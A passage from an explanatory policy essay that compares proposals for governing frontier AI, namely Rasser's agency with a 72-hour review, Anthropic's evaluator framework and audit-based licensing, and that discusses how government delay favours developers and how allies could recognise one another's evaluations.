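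These limits would have protected Anthropic in June, and the company has an obvious interest in them. They also address a real problem, since the Commerce Department acted that month on evidence that no independent body had checked. But if the developer and the evaluator both move slowly, the hospital flaw could stay open for weeks. Rasser's 72-hour check would be a useful addition to the framework.

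A third approach relies on audits. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published by Just Security, argue that rules can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that others can verify, report and independently audit. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* proposes requiring a government licence for every frontier model, which would depend on an audit by an approved outside body. A neutral technical agency would write the audit standards. The licence would count as approved a set time after the developer submitted its audit, as happens when American competition authorities review a merger and raise no objection.

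This design could help most before release, because an auditor who tested the model on hospital software might have found the problem first. If a flaw emerges later, much depends on whether the licensing body can suspend a licence while the auditors re-examine the model. The audit standard would at least help everyone agree on what to test now.

| | Rasser's agency | Anthropic's framework | Licence based on audits |
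|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the danger | The agency, with outside validation | The developer and an independent evaluator | An approved auditor |
| When the government can first act | After a 72-hour review | After an adverse assessment, possibly through a court | When it considers the licence |
| If the government is too slow | The restriction lapses | Provisional measures may end unless a court upholds them | The licence counts as approved |

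As the last row shows, government delay favours the developer in all of these designs. The same is true of a proposal from OpenAI. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the proposal would require a CAISI evaluation before release, but that CAISI could not block the model, and that the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Such deadlines are a sensible protection against indefinite delay by officials, but they also mean that Congress could weaken any of these systems by underfunding the agency, without changing the law.

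Rasser gives the most detailed plan for involving other countries. Allies would first recognise one another's security evaluations, then agree on common tests, and only in the long run align their export controls. He would begin with the ten members of the international network of testing institutes and add India, Israel, the Netherlands and Taiwan. Wassenaar's history suggests that he is right to put export controls last. Recognition also resembles the reward in the two-state game, because any two countries that accept each other's results save their companies a second evaluation, even before others join.

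In the hospital case, the British and Japanese institutes could then rely on the American finding instead of repeating the work, and could warn their own hospitals that week. Rasser also ties the level of restriction to how dangerous the model is, not to the user's nationality, so a vetted security team at a Canadian hospital could keep using the model to find and fix the flaws on the same terms as a team in Ohio.
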